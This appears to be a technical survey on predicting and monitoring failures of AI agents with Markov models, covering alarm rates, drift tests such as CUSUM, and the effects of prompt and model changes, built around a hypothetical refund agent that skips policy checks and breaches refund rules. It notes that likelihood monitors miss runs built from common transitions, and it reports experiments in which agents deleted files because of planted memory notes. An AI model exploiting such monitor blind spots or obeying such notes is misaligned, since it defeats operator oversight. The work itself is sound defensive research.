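*Learn then Bet* (2026) trains a monitor with an objective that includes a limit on false alarms. The paper tests it on a coding agent running on Ministral 3 8B, a small open model that solved 18.33% of the tasks. The monitor saved 34.46% of the tokens and raised the share of correct outputs to 21.59%, with a false-positive rate of 13.64%. These figures imply that it stopped about 30% of the failing runs and 14% of the successful ones. The gain is modest but worthwhile when most runs fail.

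### Cho and colleagues' comparison with ProbGuard

An appendix to *Automata from Agent Traces* compares the classifier with ProbGuard on the same runs:

| Dataset | ProbGuard | Cho and colleagues' classifier |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench telecom | 0.709 | 0.941 |
| τ²-bench airline | 0.723 | 0.864 |
| τ²-bench retail | 0.566 | 0.779 |
| SWE-agent | 0.683 | 0.799 |
| SWE-smith | 0.525 | 0.703 |

This version of ProbGuard uses activities as states, since nobody has written safety predicates for these datasets. Cho and colleagues treated the activities most associated with failed runs as unsafe and scored each run by the highest risk it reached at any step. They tried 20 configurations on each dataset, reversed the ranking where that helped, and reported the best result. These choices favoured ProbGuard.

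They attribute part of the gap to their automaton's more meaningful states, and say that ProbGuard's states had too few visits. That explanation is hard to accept because their automaton's states are activities too. The gap more likely arose because their classifier was trained on outcomes and used message lengths and errors, while ProbGuard had to reduce each run to one reachability probability. The comparison is good evidence that activity names alone make poor states for predicting failure, but it doesn't test ProbGuard with well-chosen predicates.

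### States chosen to predict failure

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses failure to define the model's states from the start. It first trains a small recurrent neural network to estimate, after each step, the chance that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps. The network also learns to sort steps into a few kinds of event. An adapted version of Alergia then merges histories if they led to failure at similar rates, and if the same holds after every next event they share. The original Alergia can split states over differences unrelated to failure.

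The resulting automata averaged between 5 and 32 states, depending on the benchmark. Their area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well they rank partial runs by risk, was 90.9% of the neural network's. So small automata can predict failure nearly as well as a neural network if the labels and merges use the outcomes.

Huang and colleagues set the alarm threshold on a separate set of successful runs, at a level that about 10% of them would cross at some point. At this nominal false-alarm rate, the neural network caught between 56.1% and 93.0% of failures on the four benchmarks. Two simpler detectors caught at least 81% on three of the benchmarks, but their alarms came just before the run ended, too late to save much.

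### Scoring how unusual a run is

Anomaly detection needs no outcome labels, which makes it attractive when failures are rare. Koohestani and colleagues add it to TriCEGAR by scoring each run with its log-likelihood under the learned MDP:

ℓ(run) = Σ log P(sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ₊₁), summed over the steps of the run.

Each term is zero or negative, so longer runs score lower even when nothing is wrong. For live use, TriCEGAR therefore compares runs at fixed checkpoints, such as 10, 20 and 30 steps. At checkpoint k it takes all past runs with at least k steps, cuts them to their first k, and computes the mean mₖ and standard deviation dₖ of their scores. It warns about the current run if

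ℓₖ < mₖ − z dₖ,

where z = 1.645 would flag 5% of ordinary runs if the scores followed a normal distribution. If they don't, the operator can use the lowest 5% of past scores instead. The same rule without checkpoints works for completed runs.

The formula scores only the results of the agent's actions, not how unusual its choice of tool was, so a bizarre action with a predictable result looks normal. Suppose the refund agent had closed a customer's account in state A just once, and the call had worked. With no other such call in the logs, the model would give that result a probability of 1, whereas it gives a successful policy check only 0.75. Adding log σ(a | s) to each term corrects this, because the policy would give the account closure a probability of about 1 in 250.

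Unseen transitions cause the opposite problem, because without smoothing a single one makes the whole run's likelihood zero. The first payment time-out would give a harmless run a score of minus infinity, the same as a run with ten unseen transitions, so the operator could not tell them apart. Smoothing the admissible transitions would give these runs finite scores that can be ranked.

Even with both repairs, the score measures how rare a run is, not how harmful it is. In the refund log, the completed runs have a mean score of −0.80 and a standard deviation of about 0.92 (with natural logarithms), which puts the cut-off near −2.3. If the score includes tool choices, the cut-off is near −3.5.

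| Run | Results only | With tool choices |
|---|---|---|
| Successful check, correct refund | −0.31 | −0.53 |
| Immediate refund, breach of policy | −0.92 | −2.53 |
| Two time-outs, successful check, correct refund | −3.08 | −3.75 |

Both versions flag the run in which a customer had to wait for a slow policy tool, but not the run in which the agent breached the policy. The agent breaches the policy this way in one run out of ten, which is often enough for the breach to count as normal under the model. Any run made up entirely of common pairs of activities can pass this kind of check, whatever the agent does in it.

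Koohestani and colleagues tested the detector on file operations. They generated 1,000 ordinary traces by randomising the operations, the balance of reads and writes, and the length. Another 1,000 traces contained planted anomalies such as extreme lengths, lopsided reading or writing, and malformed file paths. The detector found the length and balance anomalies but also raised the many false alarms about balance mentioned earlier. Koohestani and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates. A step counter and a ratio of reads to writes would find the same two kinds of anomaly without a model, so this test doesn't show that the likelihood adds anything.

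### Explaining what an agent does

A person reading a learned chain can tolerate errors that would make an alarm useless. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use their chains to find the turning points in an agent's security tests. In one chain, after finding a usable weakness, the agent exploited it immediately only 30% of the time and otherwise kept exploring. That inefficiency is hard to see in any single trace. The researchers still plan to test whether such chains help people understand agents. Step-by-step hints from the chains raised a smaller model's success from 1 run in 60 to 23 in 60, which is indirect evidence that the chains hold usable information.

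Huang and colleagues replay pairs of runs through their automata to find where a successful run and a failed one diverge. In a telecom example, both runs begin with the same diagnosis, but the failed run then repeats its repairs without changing the phone's network mode. They also checked an automaton of retail runs against five rules about tool use. Through this check they found violations in 21 of 265 runs that the benchmark had counted as successes.

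### What base rates do to alarms

The false-alarm rate matters most when failures are rare. Let π be the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures that a monitor catches and f the share of good runs that it flags. The share of alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Take a monitor with d = 90% and f = 10%, which would be better than most of those above, and let it watch 10,000 runs:

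| Runs that fail | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.3% (SWE-agent) | 7,587 | 157 | 98% |
| 11.5% (refund agent) | 1,035 | 885 | 54% |
| 2% (refund agent that always checks) | 180 | 980 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

The monitor separates failing runs from successful ones equally well in every row. *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) showed that the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detector's performance because intrusions are rare. Catching every failure in the 2% row would add only 20 real alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate f would have to fall to 1.8% in that row and to 0.09% in the last one.

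Few monitors come close to the low false-alarm rate needed when failures are rare. *AgentForesight* (2026) tested two general-purpose language models as auditors and measured false-alarm rates on safe runs of 85.8% for GPT-4.1 and 43.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A model trained for the task had a rate of 2.37%. If 2% of runs failed, even that model would raise about 232 false alarms in 10,000 runs, and at most 200 correct ones.

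Measuring f per step can underestimate it. A monitor that wrongly fires on 1% of steps will flag 39% of good runs that last 50 steps, if its errors are independent. The threshold therefore has to be set using whole runs, as in *PrefixGuard*.

Whether a false alarm matters depends on what follows it. *CURA* (2026), a monitor for agents that operate computers, found that stopping flagged runs outright reduced the share of fully solved tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%, while handing them over avoided the loss. If the shop pays $5 for a person to review each flagged refund and loses $50 to each breach, reviews save money when more than 10% of alarms are real. In the 2% row, 1,160 reviews cost $5,800 and prevent $9,000 in losses, but in the 0.1% row, 1,008 reviews cost $5,040 and prevent only $450.

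## What changes in prompts, tools, models and environments do to the model

A forecast from old logs is reliable only if the agent still behaves as it did when it produced them. But people edit prompts, suppliers update language models, and tools start to fail more often. Koohestani and colleagues list changes to prompts, tools and environments among the reasons an agent's behaviour may shift over time. Most of these changes alter only one part of the Markov model. Because an MDP separates the agent's choices from their results, the operator can often replace one set of probabilities and keep the rest.

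### Which part each change alters

| Change | Part of the model it alters | What the old logs still provide |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit or new language model | The policy | Outcomes of each action, if the states are fine enough |
| Tool added or removed | The set of actions, and the policy with it | Outcomes of the other tools |
| Tool fails more often | Outcomes of that tool's calls | The policy, and outcomes of the other tools |
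| Tool returns results in a new format | The rule that turns steps into states | The old counts, once someone has updated the rule |
| Different customers or tasks | Starting states, and outcomes in states that merge different tasks | Probabilities in states that don't merge them |
| Memory that grows across runs | The policy, a little with every run | Mainly what the most recent runs contain |

An edit to a tool's description belongs in the first row, because the harness puts tool definitions in the prompt. If someone changed the description of the refund agent's policy tool to "for unusual orders only", the agent would probably check the policy less often, but each call to the tool would be as likely to time out as before.

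Other tool changes affect the model's actions or its state labels. If the shop adds a tool for partial refunds, the MDP has no counts for it. The old maximum breach probability of 0.40 is then no longer a guaranteed maximum, because runs that use the new tool could breach the policy more often. If the policy tool's error message changes from "time-out" to "service unavailable", a labelling rule that searches for "time-out" may put a failed check in state B. A live monitor would then show a 2% risk for a run whose real risk is 11.5%.

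A change in the environment can alter the breach rate even if every transition probability stays the same. If the shop's website starts attaching the refund policy to half of the requests, those runs begin in B, and the overall breach rate falls to 0.5 × 0.115 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 6.8%.

New refund rules change which refunds count as breaches. The shop can relabel its old unchecked refunds under the new rules, since the agent made those without reading any rules. It can't relabel the checked refunds this way, because the agent made those after reading the old rules and would now read the new ones.

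### Recalculating the refund agent's breach rate

Suppose a new prompt asks for faster replies, and the agent now skips the check on 40% of its visits to A instead of 20%. If the old outcome estimates still hold, an unchecked refund breaches the policy 40% of the time, a check times out 25% of the time, and a checked refund breaches the policy 2% of the time. The new breach rate is

h(A) = (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.02) / (1 − 0.6 × 0.25) = 0.199.

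The shop needs to measure only one new number for this, the skip rate. It can do so by replaying recorded prompts from state A without issuing refunds, and 200 replays would estimate the rate to within about seven percentage points.

If the prompt stays the same and the policy tool's time-out rate doubles to 50%, the shop keeps the agent's policy in the model and replaces the tool's outcome probabilities, which gives the breach rate of 14.7% from the first section. This assumes that the agent reacts to repeated time-outs as it did before, but there is little evidence for that. The share of runs with at least two time-outs would rise from 4% to 16%, and the logs contain only ten visits to A after two or more time-outs. The agent skipped the check on two of those visits, which is compatible with a true skip rate from 3% to 56%. If the true skip rate after two time-outs is 50%, the breach rate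 would be 16.7%.

The prediction for the new prompt can fail for a different reason. Take the earlier case in which half of all orders are large but only 10 of the 50 unchecked refunds are for large orders. Under the new prompt the agent skips the check 40% of the time whatever the size. Half of the unchecked refunds are now for large orders, which raises the breach rate among unchecked refunds from 0.40 to 0.5125. The true total is

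h(A) = (0.4 × 0.5125 + 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.02) / 0.85 = 0.252.

| Situation | Skip rate | Time-out rate | Breaches per unchecked refund | Overall breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged runs | 20% | 25% | 40% | 11.5% |
| New prompt, same mix of unchecked refunds | 40% | 25% | 40% | 19.9% |
| Less reliable policy tool | 20% | 50% | 40% | 14.7% |
| New prompt, half of unchecked refunds large | 40% | 25% | 51% | 25.2% |

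The MDP predicted a rise of 8.4 percentage points, and the actual rise was 13.7.

### Why a new policy can change old outcome estimates

An MDP is supposed to keep the policy out of the outcome probabilities. With merged states it doesn't quite manage this. Write p(x) for the true chance that an unchecked refund breaches the policy in situation x, n(x) for the number of visits to A in that situation, and σ(x) for the chance that the agent skips the check there. The estimate from the logs is

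Σ n(x) σ(x) p(x) / Σ n(x) σ(x), with both sums over the situations merged into A.

The old policy σ is part of the weights in this formula. It cancels if p(x) is the same for every x, which is Dean and Givan's condition for merging, or if the new policy multiplies the skip rate by the same factor in every situation. Otherwise, the outcome estimate depends partly on the policy that produced the logs. The agent's earlier choices also affect the estimate through n(x). For example, a prompt that made the agent settle small orders with store credit would leave mostly large orders in A.

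Splitting A by order size fixes the forecast. With a skip rate of 40% for both sizes, the breach risk is 16.4% for small orders and 34.0% for large ones, and the average is the correct 25.2%. If the shop knows the two breach rates but not which refunds the new prompt will leave unchecked, it can conclude only that the total lies between 16.4% and 34.0%.

Actions can hide differences in the same way. A Markov model that labels actions by tool name treats calls with different arguments as the same action, and the language model writes those arguments. A new language model might calculate refund amounts more accurately, so that "issue refund" in state B would breach the policy less than 2% of the time, even though the tool and the state hadn't changed. I therefore expect outcome estimates to stay more accurate after a small prompt edit than after a change of language model.

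### A formula for small changes

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives a first-order formula for the effect of a local change on the probability R of eventual success. Let Q hold the probabilities of moving among transient states, and suppose that a change turns Q into Q + εΔ. Then

R(ε) − R(0) ≈ ε eᵀ N Δ N r,

where e selects the starting state, N is the fundamental matrix (I − Q)⁻¹ and r lists each state's probability of exiting directly to success. The product eᵀN counts the visits to each state, and Nr is the chance of eventual success from each state. The formula therefore multiplies how often a run reaches the changed transition by how much worse (or better) off it is afterwards.

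In the refund chain, a run makes 1.25 visits to A on average, and the chance of a correct refund is 0.885 from A and 0.98 from B. Doubling the time-out rate raises the probability of returning to A by 0.2 and lowers the probability of moving on to B by the same amount. The formula gives a change in the chance of a correct refund of 1.25 × 0.2 × (0.885 − 0.98) = −0.024, which raises the breach risk to 13.9%. The exact figure is 14.7%. The formula's figure is too low because it uses the original 1.25 visits to A, and the extra time-outs raise that to 1.67. For a smaller rise in the time-out rate, from 25% to 30%, the breach risk increases by 0.48 percentage points under the formula and 0.50 under the exact calculation.

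The formula can give wrong predictions for prompt edits because it holds the success exits r fixed and counts any probability that leaves Q as failure. When the refund agent skips more checks, probability leaves Q, but 60% of the extra unchecked refunds are correct. Without changes, the formula would predict a breach rate of 35% for the new prompt. Tran-Truong and Le note that a change in the success exits needs its own term. With that term, the prediction is 20.4%, close to the exact 19.9%.

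They recommend using the method to pick out which changes deserve a new benchmark run. For the refund agent, with the extra term included, one more time-out per 100 visits to A, in place of a move to B, adds 0.12 percentage points to the breach rate. One more immediate refund per 100 visits to A, also in place of a move to B, adds 0.48 points, and one more breach per 100 visits to B adds 0.75 points. A change that might affect checked refunds therefore deserves an early test, even though B contributes little to the current breach rate.

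The paper also gives a guaranteed limit on the size of the change, but it is too loose to help here. When time-outs rise from 25% to 30%, it allows the success rate to move by up to 37 percentage points. Both the formula and the limit need Δ as an input, so neither predicts how far a new prompt will move the skip rate. The published tests of both used simulated chains.

### Experiments on prompt edits

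Editing a prompt can turn an action that an agent rarely takes into one it takes in every trial. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested whether agents would delete files because of an unverified note in their memory. GPT-4.1-mini was told to analyse the note before acting. It made the deletion call in 6 of 150 trials with one version of that instruction and in all 150 with another. In a follow-up with six versions, the counts were 7, 49, 80, 127, 150 and 150.

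The versions differed in length and content as well as wording. The 150 trials repeated ten notes fifteen times each, so they are weaker evidence than 150 different cases would be, but a shift from 4% to 100% is far more than repetition could explain. GPT-5.4, by contrast, made the call in every trial without the instruction and in none with either version, so an edit tested on one language model may have a quite different effect on another.

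The effect also depends on the situation. In another of Leong's experiments, a stricter system prompt, paired with a matching user request, cut o4-mini's rate from 96% to 40.5% for one fixed note. For newly written notes, the rate was zero under both system prompts. A shop that replayed only a few familiar requests could badly misjudge the new skip rate.

The way a harness packages its messages can also change a model's behaviour. Leong compared conversations that ended with a tool result containing the note with conversations that ended with a user's message. On one set of notes, ending with the user's message instead lowered GPT-4.1-mini's rate from 28.8% to 5.2% and raised Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's from 19.2% to 54.8%. The two arrangements also differed in the number of turns and the formatting of the data. These were security tests with notes designed to cause trouble, so everyday edits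 probably have smaller effects.

A model's answers can vary even when nobody changes anything. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) reports sending GPT-4o-mini identical prompts at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. The number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs, and 57% when the prompts differed by synonyms and small rewordings. These were text answers, and an agent's actions may vary less, because differently worded answers can lead to the same tool call. Even so, testing the effect of a prompt edit requires repeated runs of both versions, or an analyst may mistake this variation for an effect of the edit.

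### Replacing the language model

*Automata from Agent Traces* contains the best evidence on what stays the same when the language model changes. The customer-service benchmark τ²-bench has traces from four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) doing the same tasks with the same tools. Cho and colleagues built one automaton that could follow every step of each model's test traces, and concluded that the harness shapes the structure of behaviour more than the language model does.

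That result is weaker than it sounds, because they built the automaton from all four models' traces. It already contained nearly every transition that any of the four used. The better test is to build an automaton from one model's traces and replay another's:

| Tasks | Steps followed, other models | AUROC, same model | AUROC, other models | Range across pairs of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 96.2% | 0.926 | 0.773 | 0.56 to 0.92 |
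| Retail | 97.2% | 0.749 | 0.681 | 0.54 to 0.79 |
| Telecom | 99.0% | 0.956 | 0.905 | 0.82 to 0.99 |
| Average | 97.5% | 0.877 | 0.786 | |

Each model's automaton follows most, but not all, of another model's steps. It followed at least 99.9% of the steps in new traces from its own model, so small samples alone don't explain the steps it missed. The four models' automata shared only 80% to 92% of their transitions. These figures contradict a passage in which Cho and colleagues write that the models differ only in their transition probabilities.

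Even a perfect structural match would be of limited use for forecasting, because two refund agents that skip the check 5% and 50% of the time have the same automaton but very different breach rates. The AUROC columns are closer to what an operator needs, since they show how well a failure classifier trained on one model's runs ranks another model's runs. The average falls from 0.877 to 0.786. Guessing scores 0.5, so the classifier loses about a quarter of its advantage over guessing, and more than a third on the airline tasks. The worst pairs score barely better than guessing. On both the airline and retail tasks, the worst result came from training the classifier on o4-mini and applying it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

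Because AUROC measures only ranking, these figures also don't show whether the predicted risks would be accurate for the new model.

Cho and colleagues are probably right that the harness determines most of which transitions are possible, at least on these tasks. After a change of language model, an operator can reasonably keep the states and the list of possible transitions as a starting point, but needs new runs to estimate the policy and any outcome probabilities that depend on what the model writes in its tool calls. All four models are much weaker than the best current ones, and nobody has shown that a much stronger model would follow the same paths through the states.

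### Changes under an unchanged model name

An operator who rents a language model through an API may not know when it changes. Leong collected cases in which the same model name gave different rates of the deletion call. The study first appeared in August 2026, and a revision in October corrected several of its main results and stated the confounds more fully:

| Model name | Rate of the deletion call | What else differed |
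|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% and 21.6% on two server fingerprints | Same system prompt and same type of note |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 33.4%, 36.7% and 80.5% on three fingerprints | Each fingerprint had different test conditions |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.7% in June, 0% in August | Different test campaigns |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% in July, 0% in August | Different script and wording |

A server fingerprint is an identifier that the API returns for the system that handled a request. The GPT-4.1 row is the only matched comparison, with 1 call in 126 trials on one fingerprint and 16 in 74 on the other. Chance would almost never produce such a gap if the trials were independent. The bottom two rows have more dramatic numbers and prove less, because a different set of instructions was enough to move GPT-4.1-mini's rate from 4% to 100% in the test described above. There is some evidence of stability over short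 periods: in three sessions on the same day, GPT-4.1-mini made the call in 98.7%, 97.3% and 98.9% of valid trials. (A fourth session returned only errors.)

Leong reached these models through an institutional gateway, so the model name returned with each answer doesn't prove which version produced it. A similar doubt applies to *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026), which used GPT-4o to judge another model's answers. The study measured "coupling", which is how far preferences learned on one kind of task carry over to another. In May 2026, coupling averaged 1.176 over eight runs. In June, with the same protocol and model name, it was exactly zero in all eight runs.

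Liu attributes the change to an unannounced update. But the requests went through a reseller, and when Liu repeated the test through a different reseller on 27 June, strong coupling returned (0.986). An exact zero in every run also looks more like a technical fault, such as judgements that never arrived, than a change in the judge's preferences. The case is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI altered GPT-4o, though it is better evidence that something between the operator and the model can change results completely.

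For a Markov model, a change's effect on the policy matters more than its cause. If the refund agent skips the check more often on one server than on another, the pooled breach rate is wrong for both, just as it is when two versions of the prompt differ in this way. The shop can separate the two groups of runs if the log records the fingerprint and the intermediary as well as the model name.

### Memory that grows across runs

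Some agents keep notes from one run to the next. The refund agent might write "policy tool is slow, regular customers are usually fine" and read this note before every later run. The note changes the text that the language model reads, so the agent's policy may change even though nobody has edited the prompt.

Suppose the skip rate climbs steadily from zero to 40% over 200 runs. The pooled log then shows a skip rate of about 20% and a breach rate of about 11%, much like the original log, but the next run has a 19.9% risk of a breach. More data from the same period would not help, because the average matches the agent's behaviour only around the midpoint. The runs are also no longer independent, since one misleading note in the agent's memory can affect every later run. Resetting the memory before each run removes the problem but also erases anything useful the agent has learned. Alternatively,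 the harness can save a copy of the memory at the start of each run, so that the model-builder can see which notes came before a change in behaviour.

### How a monitor changes the agent it watches

A monitor also changes the harness when it acts on its forecasts. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues fit ProbGuard's chain before deployment and don't update it while the monitor runs, so the chain describes an agent that never receives an alert. This makes it suitable for deciding whether to send a first alert, since that decision depends on what would happen without one. Once an alert is in the prompt, the chain still forecasts the behaviour of an agent that hasn't received it.

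In the household tests, nearly every run without a monitor either became unsafe or completed the task, but 38% of runs did neither when the monitor issued alerts at the strictest threshold. A model fitted to the unmonitored runs could not have predicted this outcome, because its data contained almost no such runs.

Halting a run does not change the agent's earlier choices, but it removes the ending from the log. At the strictest halting setting, only 13% of the household runs reached an ending. Refitting the chain on only those runs would give an unsafe rate of 20%, half the unmonitored rate, even though the agent would be just as dangerous without the monitor.

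Refitting the chain on runs with alerts can stop a monitor from sending alerts that are still needed. Suppose the refund agent's monitor sends an alert whenever the estimated chance of avoiding a breach is below 90%, and the alert cuts the skip rate from 20% to 5%. The chance from A is 88.5%, so every run gets an alert, and the breach rate falls to 4.5%. If the shop then refits the chain on these runs without recording the alerts, the estimated chance rises to 95.5%. The alerts stop, the agent again skips 20% of checks, and the breach rate returns to 11.5% until the next refit.

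Adding "has received an alert" to the state separates the agent's behaviour with alerts from its behaviour without them. The shop would still get no new data on behaviour without alerts, because every run receives an alert. It could withhold the alert from a random 5% of runs, which would cause about 3.5 extra breaches per 1,000 runs.

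## Detecting a changed agent and updating the model

A fitted model describes the agent as it was when the logs were recorded, so the model needs updating when the agent changes. The operator knows about some changes in advance, such as an edit to the prompt, but can detect others, such as a supplier's unannounced update, only from the agent's behaviour.

### Known changes

It helps to store each fitted model with a list of everything that shaped the runs behind it: the system prompt, the tool versions, the language model with its settings and server fingerprint, and the shop's refund rules. Long texts are easy to compare by hash, a short code calculated from the text that changes with even a one-word edit. If any item differs for the agent now running, the model needs to be revalidated (tested on new runs) or refitted before anyone relies on its forecasts.

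In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose a strict version of this rule for financial institutions. When a supplier releases a new version of the language model, the institution suspends the agent at once, discards its baseline and builds a new one. The new baseline requires at least 500, 200 or 50 runs, depending on the agent's tier, which reflects how much harm it could do. People review at least a tenth of those runs. Nobody may waive the rule for agents in the two riskier tiers. The institution also suspends the agent if the hash of its system prompt differs from the registered hash.

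*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) assumes that a complex run on a frontier model costs $5 to $15, so 500 runs would cost $2,500 to $7,500, and someone would also have to read 50 transcripts. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 test runs cost $227, or three cents each. Suspending the agent may be a bigger problem than the runs, because the agent then stops working whenever the supplier releases a new version. That may be acceptable for an agent that executes trades. A shop could instead let its refund agent keep looking up orders while a person approves each payment. If the supplier still offers the old version, the shop can also keep using it while testing the new one.

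The rule also fails to detect a change if the model name stays the same, because the institution learns of a new version by polling the supplier.

Revalidation can cost more than the rebuild if it covers many kinds of task. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point fall in the success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss. For 50 scenarios, that is 5,000 runs and $25,000 to $75,000 per check. The estimate of 100 runs is about right if the old success rate is known to be 90%. If the tester has to estimate both the old and new rates, each version needs about 215 runs per scenario. In Bhardwaj's tests, stopping as soon as the evidence was strong enough reduced the number of runs by 78%.

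### Comparing rows of two transition tables

Suppose the shop collects a new log in which the refund agent skips the check on 40 of 100 visits to state A. The old log has 50 skips in 250 visits. A likelihood-ratio test compares two explanations: either one skip rate produced both logs, or each log has its own. The test statistic is

G = 2 Σ c ln(own rate / pooled rate),

where c is a count from one of the logs, and the sum covers both logs and every entry in the row. Here the pooled skip rate is 90/350, or 25.7%, and G is 14.2. If the agent had not changed, G would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and 14.2 about once in 6,000 comparisons.

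The same test is weaker when applied to the chain. The chain's row for A has four entries (stay in A, go on to B, correct refund, breach), so G has to exceed 7.81 to be significant at the 5% level. If only the skip rate has changed, G is still 14.2, but a value that large would occur by chance about once in 400 comparisons. With an MDP, the operator can test the agent's choices separately from the results of each action, and can also see which of them changed.

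The usual thresholds for G are unreliable for rare events, such as three breaches in 150 visits. One can instead shuffle whole runs between the two logs many times, recompute G each time, and count how often it exceeds the observed value.

Any such threshold should take into account the sizes of the two logs. Narayanan and Nagaraj compare the average of 500 baseline runs with the average of the latest 100, using numerical summaries of the agent's written reasoning. They found that a threshold set by comparing two halves of the baseline, 250 runs each, would flag an unchanged agent about 90% of the time, because an average of 100 runs is noisier than an average of 250. Drawing samples of 500 and 100 runs from the baseline instead solved the problem. Their method then flagged all seven changed agents and passed all ten unchanged ones, but the data were synthetic and the planted changes were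 large, so this result doesn't show how well the method finds small changes.

### The CUSUM test

The likelihood-ratio test assumes that the amount of new data is fixed in advance, so an operator who repeats it every night will eventually get a false alarm. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test is designed for continuous use. Page introduced it in a 1954 paper on industrial inspection, which *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) cites as a starting point for monitoring deployed AI systems.

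To test whether the refund agent's skip rate has risen from 20% to 40%, the operator keeps a running total that starts at zero. Each visit to A changes the total by the logarithm of how much better the new rate explains the agent's choice:

- a skip adds ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.693;
- a check subtracts 0.288, because ln(0.6/0.8) = −0.288.

If the total would fall below zero, it goes back to zero. In symbols,

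Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(p₁(xₜ)/p₀(xₜ))),

where xₜ is the choice at visit t, and p₀ and p₁ are its probabilities under the old and new rates. For the choices check, skip, skip, check, skip, the total goes 0, 0.69, 1.39, 1.10, 1.79. Returning to zero matters because a long normal period would otherwise build up a large negative total, and a real change would take a long time to cancel it.

The operator raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, such as ln 1000, or 6.91. At that threshold, an alarm means that some recent stretch of visits is at least 1,000 times more probable at a 40% skip rate than at 20%. Ten skips in a row would be enough to trigger it. If nothing changes, a false alarm takes at least 1,000 visits on average, and more than 10,000 for these two rates.

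The delay in detecting a real change is roughly the threshold divided by the average gain per visit. At a skip rate of 40%, the average gain is 0.4 × 0.693 − 0.6 × 0.288 = 0.105, so detection takes about 6.91/0.105 = 66 visits. After the change, the agent makes 1.18 visits to A per run, so 66 visits take about 56 runs.

| What changes | Old rate | New rate | Observations until alarm | Runs until alarm |
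|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip rate in A | 20% | 40% | 66 visits | 56 |
| Skip rate in A | 20% | 25% | 940 visits | 760 |
| Time-outs of the policy tool | 25% | 50% | 48 checks | 36 |
| Breaches after a check | 2% | 4% | 870 refunds | 1,160 |
| Overall breach rate | 11.5% | 19.9% | 240 outcomes | 240 |

The first and last rows describe the same change, a prompt that raises the skip rate to 40%. Watching the agent's choices reveals it in about a quarter of the runs that watching outcomes would need, and nobody has to check whether each refund was correct. Bhardwaj found a similar advantage: a test on summaries of whole traces detected changes 86% of the time when a pass-or-fail test never did. (A change in behaviour may still be harmless.)

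Small changes take far longer to detect. The 940 visits in the second row are partly due to an unnecessarily high threshold, which makes false alarms much rarer than in the first test. Lowering it to match the first test's false-alarm rate would cut the delay to about 640 visits.

The table's figures apply when the operator has guessed the new rate correctly. A test for a rise to 40% has a positive average gain only if the true skip rate is above 29%, so it would almost never detect a rise to 25%. An operator who wants to detect both rises should run a test for each.

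Thresholds also have to suit the agent. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a trial in which researchers developed alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. The CUSUM test detected drift in 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler rule raised an alarm in 11 and 16 of these conversations, but also in 6 and 3 of the 12 that had not drifted. Another monitor in the study could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first planned change came at turn 34, because it had to fill a 20-turn window and then ignored the first 20 values from it.

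The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the choices at successive visits are independent, which holds if state A is Markov. If the agent skips more often after several time-outs, skips cluster and the total reaches the threshold more often than the guarantee allows. Xie recommends testing for a change in behaviour given the history. For the refund agent, that would mean using separate old rates for visits with and without earlier time-outs.

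### Testing many transitions at once

A larger model may have 100 transition probabilities to watch. If each gets its own test at the 5% level, about five will raise a false alarm even when nothing has changed. Dividing the 5% by 100, so that each test uses a 0.05% level, keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. The G of 14.2 would still be significant at that level.

With 100 CUSUM tests, the same correction adds ln 100, or 4.6, to each threshold. A rise in the skip rate from 20% to 40% then takes 110 visits to detect instead of 66, which is a modest increase for monitoring 100 times as many probabilities.

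Adding up G over all the rows gives a single test for the whole table. It works well when many probabilities have changed a little, but it can hide a large change in one row. In a model with 40 free probabilities, the total has to exceed 55.8 to signal a change, and chance alone contributes about 40. This test would miss the refund agent's change more than half the time. Testing only the transitions that affect the breach risk most is usually better, and a sensitivity formula like the one in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* can identify them.

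### A changed agent or a changed task mix?

An alarm means that the data no longer fit the old rate, but the agent may not have changed. In the earlier case, half of all orders are large. Per visit to A, the agent skips the check 33% of the time for small orders and 8% for large ones, which gives the overall rate of 20%. If large orders fall to a tenth of the total, the overall skip rate rises to 31% even though the agent has not changed. The CUSUM test for a rise to 40% would raise an alarm after about 560 visits.

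If the log records order size, the operator can run the test separately for small and large orders, and neither skip rate will have changed. The operator can't do this for differences that nobody logged, such as a new kind of customer.

Replaying a fixed set of recorded prompts from state A controls for those too, because the tasks are the same each time. If the skip rate has risen among live customers but not in the replays, the language model probably hasn't changed, and the cause is more likely the customers, the tools or the agent's memory. To test a prompt edit, the shop replaces the old system prompt in the recordings with the new one.

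Comparing only the choice of tool can miss changes in an agent's behaviour. *DriftGuard* (2026), a method for finding drift caused by an agent's memory, compares paired continuations of a run and records separately whether the tool, its arguments or the structure of the calls has changed. It also measures changes in outcomes on their own, since a different plan may work just as well. If the refund agent started to pay the wrong amounts, the skip rate would look normal, and the change would show up only in the arguments or the outcomes.

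### Instruments for measuring drift

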